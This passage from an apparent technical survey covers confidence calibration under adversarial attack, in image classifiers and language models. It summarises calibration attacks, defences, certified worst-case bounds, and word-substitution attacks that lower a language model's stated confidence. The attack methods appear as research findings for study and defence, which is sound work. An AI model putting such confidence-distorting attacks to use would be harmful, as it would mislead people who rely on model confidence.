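Limiting the slope of other networks has had mixed effects on calibration. The attention step of a vision transformer compares patches of the image with each other, usually by multiplying their features, and the slope of this comparison has no upper limit. In *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) based the comparison on the distance between the features instead and scaled the result to limit the slope. On CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8% at about the same accuracy. They used the best test ECE reached during training for each version, which makes all the figures look somewhat better than they should, and they did not test the networks against attacks.

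Ye and colleagues also list earlier results for convolutional networks, some of which used spectral normalization. This technique rescales a layer's weights so that the layer stretches distances by at most a chosen factor.

| Network | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| Spectral normalization | 2.5% | 9.8% |
| Gaussian process as last layer | 2.9% | 6.4% |
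| Both (SNGP) | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Gradient penalty (DUQ) | 3.4% | 11.9% |

Spectral normalization alone did not improve calibration, but it helped a great deal when the last layer was a Gaussian process, whose predictions become less certain as an input's features move away from those of the training images. This works only if the earlier layers roughly preserve distances between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), which describes this combination, called SNGP, treats distance from the training data and distance to the decision boundary as separate sources of uncertainty. SNGP's good calibration is therefore not evidence that limiting $L$ is enough by itself.

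The limits in such work are also often too loose to restrain confidence. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports an ECE of 2.60% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with spectral normalization and 2.58% without it. Each layer could stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, which in a plain chain of 18 layers allows an $L$ of about 387 million, whereas LiST ended at 35. However, on datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others, *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions* (2024) found that spectral normalization brought a network's uncertainty closer to its actual accuracy.

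A gradient penalty is a softer alternative. It adds a term to the loss that penalizes steep slopes at the training images but sets no limit elsewhere. Hoffman (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, found that such a penalty made networks considerably more robust to random and adversarial changes. The penalty in DUQ is meant to help the network recognize unfamiliar inputs, so it discourages slopes that are too shallow as well as too steep. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the strength of this penalty and tested the networks on rotated handwritten digits. The stronger the penalty, the worse the network's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.83.

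## Attacks on confidence, and miscalibration that looks like robustness

An image counts toward robust accuracy if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed change flips the prediction. The confidence can still change substantially. With two classes, an attack that lowers the margin from 4 to 0.1 doesn't change the predicted class but cuts the confidence from 98% to 52%. A network could therefore have high robust accuracy and good calibration on clean images, yet be badly miscalibrated on slightly altered ones.

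The opposite mistake is also possible. Extreme confidence scores can make common attacks fail, so that a badly calibrated network appears robust.

### Attacks that leave the predicted class alone

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced the first attack on a network's confidence that leaves its predictions unchanged. The attack lowers the network's confidence in correct answers and raises its confidence in wrong ones. A lender that approves only the loans with the most confident predictions of repayment would then approve many bad ones, and checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. But the attacker must know the correct answers or have another model that predicts them well.

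The damage can be measured by averaging the error rates among the most confident 1% of predictions, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. If a network's overall error rate is $e$, the worst possible average is $e\,(1+\ln(1/e))$, which it reaches when every wrong answer has higher confidence than every right one. The table gives this average for ImageNet networks. The small attack changes each color value by at most 0.13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, and the larger one by at most 1.3.

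| Network | No attack | Small attack | Larger attack | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 7.3% | 14.5% | 57.0% | 57.4% |

The larger attack almost completely reversed the confidence ranking, placing wrong answers above right ones. Nearly all of the 20% of predictions in which EfficientNet-B0 was most confident were wrong, although its accuracy was still 77.7%. Its Brier score, summed over the classes, rose from 0.32 to 0.82.

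The small attack did only about a third as much damage to the ensemble and the adversarially trained network, but the larger one did hardly less. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection, but they tested only one such network, and its training method uses adversarial examples mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images. The small attack is also less of a threat in practice than in the table, because saving the image in a format that rounds pixel values to whole steps would erase it.

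An attacker who could see only the predicted classes needed larger changes. Changes of up to 13 steps per color value raised EfficientNet-B0's average error rate to 30%.

### The effect on calibration error

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured the damage from their attacks as ECE. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and German traffic signs. They used four kinds of attack, all of which change the model's confidence but leave the predicted class unchanged. An underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every input, and an overconfidence attack raises it. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones. The fourth attack moves each confidence toward a random value.

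| Attack | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Transformer, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, traffic signs | Transformer, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Underconfidence | 54.0% | 57.2% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| Overconfidence | 12.4% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 60.6% | 61.6% | 41.9% | 51.9% |
| Random confidence | 55.8% | 54.9% | 39.9% | 45.4% |

Overconfidence attacks do little harm here because overconfidence cannot exceed the error rate, which is 12% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and lower in the other columns. They even improved the transformer's calibration, because it was underconfident before the attack.

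In theory, a maximum miscalibration attack could raise the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 to 99% by giving right answers a confidence of 1% and wrong ones 100%. Obadinma and colleagues measured only about 60%, and attribute the shortfall to the limited number of steps they allowed. But the attack also stops lowering a confidence once the top two classes nearly tie, which can happen just below 50%. If the 88% of answers that were right ended at 45% confidence and the wrong ones at 100%, the ECE would be 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 100% ≈ 60%.

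Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. Starting from 80% confidence, the attack on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 needed an average of 6.5 queries to the network to lower confidence by 10 points and 9.8 to raise it by the same amount. The softmax function explains the difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 80% to 70% requires a change of 0.54 in the margin, while raising it to 90% requires 0.81.

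Attacks on confidence are also harder to detect than ordinary attacks. One standard detector separated ordinary attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC was 0.71 for underconfidence attacks and 0.52 for overconfidence attacks, which is barely better than guessing.

### How defences fared

The next table shows the effect of a maximum miscalibration attack on ResNet-50 networks with different defences, again on CIFAR-100.

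| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave no protection against attacks. One of the two defences that Obadinma and colleagues designed trains the network on calibration attacks. With ResNet-50, it did worse than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets. This may be because calibration attacks never change the predicted class, so training on them does less to move the decision boundary away from the images.

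Their other defence, compression scaling, did best overall. It moves low confidences into a higher and narrower range, on the assumption that an accurate network should rarely have low confidence. Its low ECE is weak evidence that it works, because a program that reported 88% for every image would have an ECE of zero under any of these attacks, which leave accuracy at 88%. Compression scaling also keeps the confidences in the same order, so wrong answers that the attack has lifted above right ones remain above them, and the method would not help someone who rejects the least confident answers.

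The steadiest network came from the RobustBench collection. The attack raised its ECE only from 19.0% to 20.9%, but its calibration was already poor before the attack, and its accuracy was 62%.

### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 RobustBench networks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. They measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities, which is zero if one class has all the probability and about 2.3 if ten classes share it equally. For each image, they searched for the allowed changes that make the entropy as high and as low as possible. The uncertainty span is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy, so a small span means an attacker can change the network's uncertainty only slightly.

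They also offer a theory of why adversarial training should help. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of class A for an image is $z$, and an attack can shift the network's probability by $\beta$ in either direction. The adversarial training loss is then lowest when the network gives A the probability

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.82, so the best network for attacked images is underconfident on clean ones. An overconfidence attack must then raise confidence by more. Underconfidence attacks should also be weaker, because uncertainty peaks at the decision boundary and attacks can move fewer images there. The theory assumes that training finds the ideal solution, and Ledda and colleagues describe it as a guide rather than a final account.

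Fourteen of the fifteen CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident on clean images, by 9 to 39 points. The table shows five of them, with negative numbers for underconfidence.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Gap, clean | Gap, overconfidence attack | Gap, underconfidence attack | Uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.5% | −39 points | −29 points | −44 points | 0.34 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1% | −27 points | −19 points | −34 points | 0.37 |
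| WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1% | −9 points | +1 point | −17 points | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.3% | −9 points | +6 points | −22 points | 0.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.9% | −15 points | −4 points | −33 points | 0.92 |

The overconfidence attack brought all five networks closer to calibration. It was more harmful on ImageNet, where it left four of the eight networks overconfident by 12 to 28 points.

Robust accuracy did not predict the span well. The WideResNet-28-10 resists ordinary attacks on 11% more of the test images than the ResNet-18 does, but its span is almost three times as large. The ResNet-18's span is small mainly because its confidence is always low. Dividing any network's scores by a very high temperature would push every entropy to its maximum and shrink the span almost to zero, so ranking networks by span favors underconfident ones.

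These tables contain no ordinary networks for comparison. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested both kinds with four attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged. The last column gives the result for the most harmful attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | ECE before attack | Highest ECE under attack |
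|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training greatly reduces how much an attack can worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the ordinary network was under attack. A fairer comparison would first correct both networks with temperature scaling. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1. This would improve its calibration on clean images, but it would also make moderate confidences more sensitive to changes in the margin, which might remove some of the protection.

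### Guaranteeing calibration in the worst case

A failed attack does not prove that calibration is safe, because a better attack might succeed. Emde and colleagues therefore compute how bad calibration could become under any change up to a given Euclidean size. They build on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times (100,000 in their main tests) and combines the network's outputs. The combined output changes slowly as the image changes, so they can guarantee that the predicted class stays the same and that its confidence stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. The guarantee relies on random samples, so it has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in these tests).

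The worst Brier score follows directly. They use a version that compares only the confidence with the outcome, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since the attack cannot change which answers are right, it does most harm by moving every right answer to its lower limit and every wrong one to its upper limit:

$$\text{worst Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

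Here is the calculation for two predictions.

| Prediction | Confidence | Guaranteed limits | Squared error now | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.90 | 0.70 to 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | 0.185 | 0.365 |

Whatever the attacker does within the size limit, the Brier score of these two predictions cannot exceed 0.365.

The worst ECE is harder to find because it depends on how the predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose there are two bins, below and above 0.5. The confidences that maximize the Brier score, 0.70 for the right answer and 0.80 for the wrong one, fall into the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.25. If the attacker instead moves the wrong answer to 0.49, the two predictions fall into different bins, and the ECE rises to (0.30 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.395. With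 thousands of images, there are too many ways to assign predictions to bins to try them all, so Emde and colleagues use a solver that finds one with a high ECE, but not necessarily the highest. Their figure is therefore an estimate, not a guaranteed upper bound like the one for the Brier score.

They also fine-tuned adversarially trained networks on attacks designed to worsen calibration. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks with similar certified accuracy, the share of images with a guaranteed correct prediction. For the fine-tuned networks, it shows the better of two versions.

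| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, fine-tuned | Worst Brier, adversarial training | Worst Brier, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 0.289 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 0.363 | 0.249 |

Fine-tuning helped most against large changes, though the worst-case ECE was still very high, at 41%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward fine-tuning, because the table shows the best of 16 fine-tuned variants per method for each starting network. But Emde and colleagues also report that more fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training could not match these results. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1 to 2%.

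This result is better than the one Obadinma and colleagues got with a similar idea. Two differences are that the attacks in this fine-tuning may also change the predicted class and that the networks had already gone through adversarial training.

### Bounds for medical images

Randomized smoothing requires many predictions per image and usually a network trained on noisy images. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a simpler method that works with any finished network and bounds the calibration error of each confidence bin separately. For a bin with $m$ images and changes up to a Euclidean size of $R$, the bound is

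$$\text{gap under attack} \le \text{gap on clean images} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2m}} + L\,R$$

The second term allows for chance variation in a small sample. The third uses $L$, the highest rate at which the confidence changes around any image in the bin. If a bin has 200 images, a gap of 0.05 on clean images and $L = 1.5$, the bound for image changes of size 0.1 is 0.05 + 0.096 + 0.15 ≈ 0.30.

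They tested the method on 11 medical image datasets, including blood cells and retinal scans, with five kinds of altered images. With two sizes of vision transformer, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the bins on the eight datasets whose test images resemble the training images. Simpler bounds, which use the calibration error measured on altered validation images as the limit, held for fewer than half of the bins.

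However, the bound is loose. For the same two transformers, it differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, so a bin with an actual gap of 10 percentage points might get a bound of 50. The bound also failed more often on three datasets with a shift between training and test images. With a ResNet-18, it held for only 23% of the bins under the strongest attacks.

This guarantee fails more often than a true one would, for several reasons. Fillioux and colleagues measure the slope $L$ only at the images, but the confidence may change faster a short distance away. They also use one sample-size term for all bins, because some bins contain very few images. And the formula does not fully account for attacks that change the predicted class, which lower the accuracy as well as the confidence. They call the work an exploratory first step.

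### Miscalibration that makes attacks fail

One RobustBench network in the study by Ledda and colleagues had an uncertainty span of only 0.15, by far the smallest. They marked this result as unreliable because gradient-based attacks are known to fail on networks of this design, even when there are changes to the input that would succeed. Extreme confidence can make these attacks fail in the same way on an otherwise ordinary network.

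Many attacks choose small changes to the input by measuring how the probabilities respond. With two classes, a small change in the margin changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. At a margin of 4, this factor is 0.018. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 raises the margin to 80 and lowers the factor to about $10^{-35}$. The computer then rounds the confidence to exactly 1 before and after almost any change to the input, so an attack can't use it to choose between changes. But the decision boundary has not moved, so the input is as close to it as before.

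Underconfidence can also hide the signal, though less completely. At a very high temperature, all probabilities are so close to 50% that rounding errors obscure the differences between them.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with language classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Their main example is DeBERTa, a transformer they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Each version classified 88% to 89% of unaltered reviews correctly. The table shows accuracy under two attacks, one that replaces words with similar ones and one that misspells them. For the "corrected" columns, they searched for successful changes to the reviews using a copy of the network with a more suitable temperature, then tested those changes on the original network.

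| Classifier | Average confidence | Word attack | Word attack, corrected | Spelling attack | Spelling attack, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | – | 20.1% | – |
| Ordinary, very low temperature | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary, very high temperature | 50.00% | 21.0% | 17.8% | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Adversarial training (DDi-AT) | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
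| Adversarial training (PGD), normalized updates | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

The low temperature tripled the accuracy under attack without changing any predictions on the original reviews. Correcting the temperature removed almost all of this apparent robustness. Ordinary temperature scaling on held-out reviews was enough for the overconfident classifiers, but Raina and colleagues had to correct the underconfident one by searching for the temperature at which the attack worked best.

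The last two rows are more worrying, because those classifiers were made overconfident by accident. The cause was gradient normalization, which rescales every update of the weights to the same length during training. Updates normally shrink as the loss approaches zero, but normalization prevents this, which probably lets the margins keep growing. Removing it lowered the average confidence of DDi-AT from 99.97% to 97.0%, and adding it to ordinary training produced the same overconfidence. A researcher who compared DDi-AT with an ordinary classifier would have credited adversarial training with a gain of almost 39 points on the word attack, when the real gain was less than 1.

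### Changing the temperature during training

Applying a temperature during training can also produce real robustness. Raina and colleagues divided the scores by 200 in the training loss, so the network needed much larger score differences to reach the same confidence. They measured robustness after correcting the temperature, and used gradient normalization in both versions.

| Test | Ordinary training temperature | Training temperature of 200 |
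|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 88.6% | 87.6% |
| Word attack (BAE) | 32.4% | 35.8% |
| Word attack (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 26.8% |
| Word attack (PWWS) | 21.4% | 31.5% |
| Spelling attack (DeepWordBug) | 21.1% | 35.2% |

The high temperature lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 point and raised accuracy under attack by 3 to 14 points. It also improved every kind of adversarial training tested, except against an attack whose examples were already in the training data, where accuracy fell from 37.4% to 36.4%. Extremely high temperatures reduced accuracy again.

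Raina and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps between scores make the predicted class harder to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger scores alone leave the distance to the boundary unchanged, so training must have changed the boundary too. Perhaps the network did not use fine differences between inputs because confidence was harder to gain, as in the experiment by Béthune and colleagues. Whether this happens in DeBERTa is unknown, and Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

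### Measuring distance independently of the score scale

An attack that depends on the scale of the scores can create a false link between vulnerability and calibration. If the attack stalls on images with confidence near 100%, those images will seem hard to attack. They will also look well calibrated, because the network is nearly always right about them. Sorting images by measured distance would then partly sort them by confidence, even if their true distances were unrelated to calibration.

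Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. A training method that makes a network extremely overconfident may seem to improve its robustness while worsening its calibration, when it has only worsened the calibration.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, which Qin and colleagues used for their ten groups, is less affected by this problem because it compares scores instead of probabilities. But it still depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as multiplying the attack's weighting constant by ten. Searching over many constants for each image, instead of the three that Qin and colleagues tried, largely removes this dependence.

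A direct test is to repeat the attack on copies of the network at several temperatures. The true distances are the same for every copy, so any difference in the measured distances comes from the attack. If the smallest successful change the attack finds for an image is 0.8 at one temperature and 0.3 at another, the image's true distance is at most 0.3. A researcher can keep the smallest value for each image, sort the images again, and check whether the trend in calibration or stability remains.

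## Whether the link holds in language models

For images, Qin and colleagues found that predictions on easily attacked inputs are less stable and generally worse calibrated. In language models, the evidence is strongest for stability. Retrained copies of a model tend to disagree on the texts where small disturbances change its output, although the researchers who found this used random noise, not attacks. The evidence about calibration is indirect, and nobody appears to have measured all three properties on the same texts.

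### What the three properties become

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can change a token by 1%, so text has no exact equivalent of adversarial distance. Researchers either alter the text, by substituting synonyms, adding typing errors or rewording it, or change the numbers that represent the text inside the network. A change to these numbers has a Euclidean length, like a change to an image, but the changed numbers usually don't correspond to any real text.

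A language model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from a number the model outputs when prompted ("I am 80% sure"), or from how often it repeats its answer when given the same question again. Any of these measures can be badly calibrated even when another is well calibrated.

Stability needs the most care because predictions can vary in two ways. Engineers usually fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on a specific task, and repeating this with a new random seed can produce a copy that answers differently. A single model can also answer the same prompt differently, because it normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities. This second kind of variation disappears if the model always takes the most probable token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), a comparison of several open models, found identical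 accuracy in every repeated run with that setting. Two fine-tuned copies could therefore each give the same answers every time and still disagree with each other.

### Predicting which answers change after retraining

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, tried to predict disagreement between fine-tuned copies of a model from the behavior of one copy. They turned table rows, such as records of loan applicants, into sentences, then fine-tuned 40 copies of T0, a language model from 2021, to classify them, using a different random seed for each copy.

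To score an input $x$, they take its internal representation, draw 30 random points close to it, and run the model on each. If $f(x)$ is the model's confidence in its predicted class and $f(x_i)$ is the probability of the same class at a nearby point, the local stability is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl|f(x) - f(x_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.9 and three nearby points give 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. Their average is 0.817 and their average deviation from 0.9 is 0.117. The score is the difference between the two, 0.70.

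The formula is simpler than it looks. A nearby point with a higher probability adds as much to the first sum as to the second, so only drops matter:

$$S(x) = f(x) - \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\bigl(0,\ f(x) - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

The score is the confidence minus twice the average drop. Where the score predicts disagreement better than confidence alone, the improvement must come from the drops, which measure sensitivity near the input. The ten-group experiment on images could not separate this sensitivity from confidence.

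The table shows results for copies trained on 128 examples. The last two columns give the absolute values of the rank correlations with the disagreement rate on each input.

| Dataset | Error rate | Disagreement rate | Correlation, confidence | Correlation, local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 16% | 8% | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| German Credit | 29% | 6% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Diabetes | 28% | 11% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
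| Bank | 25% | 7% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Heart | 17% | 3% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Car | 14% | 5% | 0.26 | 0.91 |

Local stability was a much better predictor than confidence on four datasets. Confidence did almost as well on Diabetes and slightly better on German Credit. Hamman and colleagues also fine-tuned copies on points in a plane, where they could draw the decision boundaries. Each copy had small patches of the wrong class in regions where it should have been confident, and the locations of these patches differed between copies. The patches resemble the fragments that Somepalli and colleagues saw in some image classifiers, and they would explain why high confidence is a poor sign of stability here.

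The paper also proves a guarantee, but with 30 points it is so weak that the correlations are much better evidence. With $k$ points, the average copy's confidence is no more than $\epsilon$ below the score with probability at least $1 - e^{-k\epsilon^2/32}$. For $k = 30$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, that probability bound is 4%. Raising the bound to 95% for the same $\epsilon$ would take about 2,400 points per input.

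The paper reports that in a test on hospital records, 20% of the predictions had a confidence of at least 0.75 but a local stability below 0.75. This figure is doubtful because the same breakdown puts another 22% at a confidence below 0.75 and a stability of at least 0.75. Under the published formula, stability can never exceed confidence, so the breakdown must come from some other calculation.

The averages from that test fit the formula. Correct predictions had an average confidence of 0.90 and an average stability of 0.87, while incorrect ones averaged 0.80 and 0.57. Taken at face value, the average drop from confidence to stability was about eight times as large for incorrect predictions as for correct ones. This suggests that sensitivity may reveal errors that confidence misses, but it is not a measurement of calibration.

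### Copies that share their mistakes

The error and disagreement rates in the table can be used to check whether the votes of repeated runs were calibrated, which Hamman and colleagues did not set out to do. If the votes were calibrated, two copies of a model would disagree as often as one copy is wrong, but they disagreed only 18% to 50% as often. ResNet-18 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images disagreed about 90% as often as one was wrong. On German Credit, the votes must be miscalibrated by at least 0.23 on the measure of Jiang and colleagues.

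The copies all start from the same pretrained weights and are trained on few examples, so they probably inherit many of the same mistakes. The German Credit result may have a simpler explanation. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so copies that approved everyone would be roughly as accurate as these and would always give the same predictions as each other.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses agreement as a sign of correctness. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) studies it for a system that passes doubtful cases to a human expert. The system scores each case by averaging the probabilities of several fine-tuned copies of a model, measuring how far the average is from 0.5, and subtracting the average change in each copy's probability at nearby points. If three copies give 0.9,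 0.8 and 0.7 and their probabilities typically change by 0.1 nearby, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Cases with low scores go to the expert.

They tested this on T0 and on BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. Using several copies let far fewer errors through than using one, but led to moderately more referrals. Their guarantee that small ensembles score inputs much as a very large one would applies only to inputs on which all copies already give similar probabilities. Confident mistakes that every copy shares can also still get through, as with the medical image networks of Lockfisch and colleagues.

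### Typing errors and calibration

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, measured sensitivity and calibration on the same questions, without retraining any models. They altered French multiple-choice questions from seven kinds of task by removing apostrophes, removing accents, or replacing letters with their neighbors on the keyboard. They calculated confidence from the token probabilities of the answer options. The table compares the original questions with the more heavily altered versions, where about 5% to 10% of the words changed. For the last column, they fitted a temperature on other, unaltered questions.

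| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | ECE, original | ECE, altered | ECE, altered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4% | 77.1% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 80.0% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4% | 61.1% | 24.0% | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9% | 74.7% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7% | 78.0% | 16.4% | 16.6% | 3.1% |

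Calibration and loss of accuracy look unrelated across the six models. Gemma-3-27B lost the least accuracy but had an ECE of 16%, while Qwen3-8B lost the most and had an ECE of about 5%. The rank correlation between the original ECE and the loss of accuracy is −0.03, though six models are too few to establish much. Rescaling Gemma's scores with a single temperature removed most of its calibration error, so the error came mainly from the scale of the scores.

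Within each model, most of the correct answers that became wrong came from the quarter of questions with the smallest gap between the top two probabilities. This is to be expected, since answers change most easily when those probabilities are nearly equal. The design is close to that of the image experiment, but Yu and colleagues sorted the questions by the model's own probabilities, not by the size of the change needed to flip the answer. They also do not report the ECE for each quarter.

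They do report a shift in one range of confidence. Among answers that Qwen3-14B gave with 40% to 50% confidence, 51% were right on the original questions and 34% on the altered ones, though average confidence was 46% on both. This is one range in one of six models, so chance may explain part of the shift. If the shift is real, typing errors can make a model overconfident on questions it is unsure about without changing its overall ECE much.

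Random typing errors are also a much weaker test than an attack.

### Attacks on stated confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attacked the confidence that a model states in words. Their attack deletes each word of a question in turn and records how much the stated confidence changes. It then replaces the most influential words with synonyms, one at a time, to lower the confidence. The attacker needs only the model's written replies. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack that also uses stated confidence, to guide the search for wording that changes the answer.

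Obadinma and Zhu tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, both long since superseded, on medical questions, common misconceptions and yes-or-no puzzles. On average, replacing words with synonyms lowered the models' stated confidence by 5.8 points and changed 22% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. Randomly substituting, swapping and deleting words changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, though deleting a word can change the question's meaning.

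Wrong answers were therefore easier to change, as with images. When GPT-3.5-turbo reasoned step by step about the yes-or-no puzzles, the synonyms changed 7% of its right answers and 49% of its wrong ones, while its average stated confidence fell only from 94.7% to 93.7%. The model was evidently uncertain about many of these answers despite its high stated confidence. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question normally becomes right when it changes, so if the model had started at 70% accuracy, the attack would have raised it to about 80%.

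Ordinary rewording has a smaller effect on stated confidence. In *Look It Up* (2025), researchers asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini's calibration was similar across five rewordings of the prompt in most subjects. According to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), changing the request for confidence shifts the stated number more than changing the request for an answer, and stated confidence is less stable in models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of these wordings was chosen to distort confidence, so the results are not evidence that stated confidence resists attacks.

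### Agreement as a measure of confidence

If wrong answers change more easily than correct ones, how often an answer changes can be used to measure confidence in it. Yang and Chen (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, ask a model the same question in several wordings and use the agreement among its answers as its confidence. If seven of ten wordings produce the answer "B", the confidence in "B" is 70%. They found these confidences much better calibrated than their baseline. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also reports better calibration from sampling over paraphrases, with no loss of accuracy, and estimates how much of a model's uncertainty comes from the wording alone.

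In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), researchers used five kinds of prompt to ask models whether one variable directly causes another. Agreement between the answers was more trustworthy for some models and datasets than for others.

Agreement between repeated answers to the same wording also helps predict accuracy. For models that judged the similarity of stories, *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between accuracy and agreement over ten samples, compared with 0.10 between accuracy and stated confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to teach a model to state a confidence based on agreement. Researchers sample several answers to each question and measure how much they agree. Raw agreement is not perfectly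 calibrated, so they look up how often answers with that level of agreement are right and fine-tune the model to state this frequency.

The disagreement theorem applies to wordings as well as to training runs, since its proof relies only on votes. If agreement across wordings is calibrated, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions must also give different answers to two wordings of a question 25% of the time. Training the model to answer every wording alike, without making it more accurate, therefore makes it more robust to rewording but makes agreement useless as a measure of confidence.

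### Disturbing the model's internal state

Asking a question ten times is slow. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, look for the same kind of signal inside the model. Their method, CCPS, works on each token of an answer:

1. Take the model's last internal state before it produces the token.
2. Find the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
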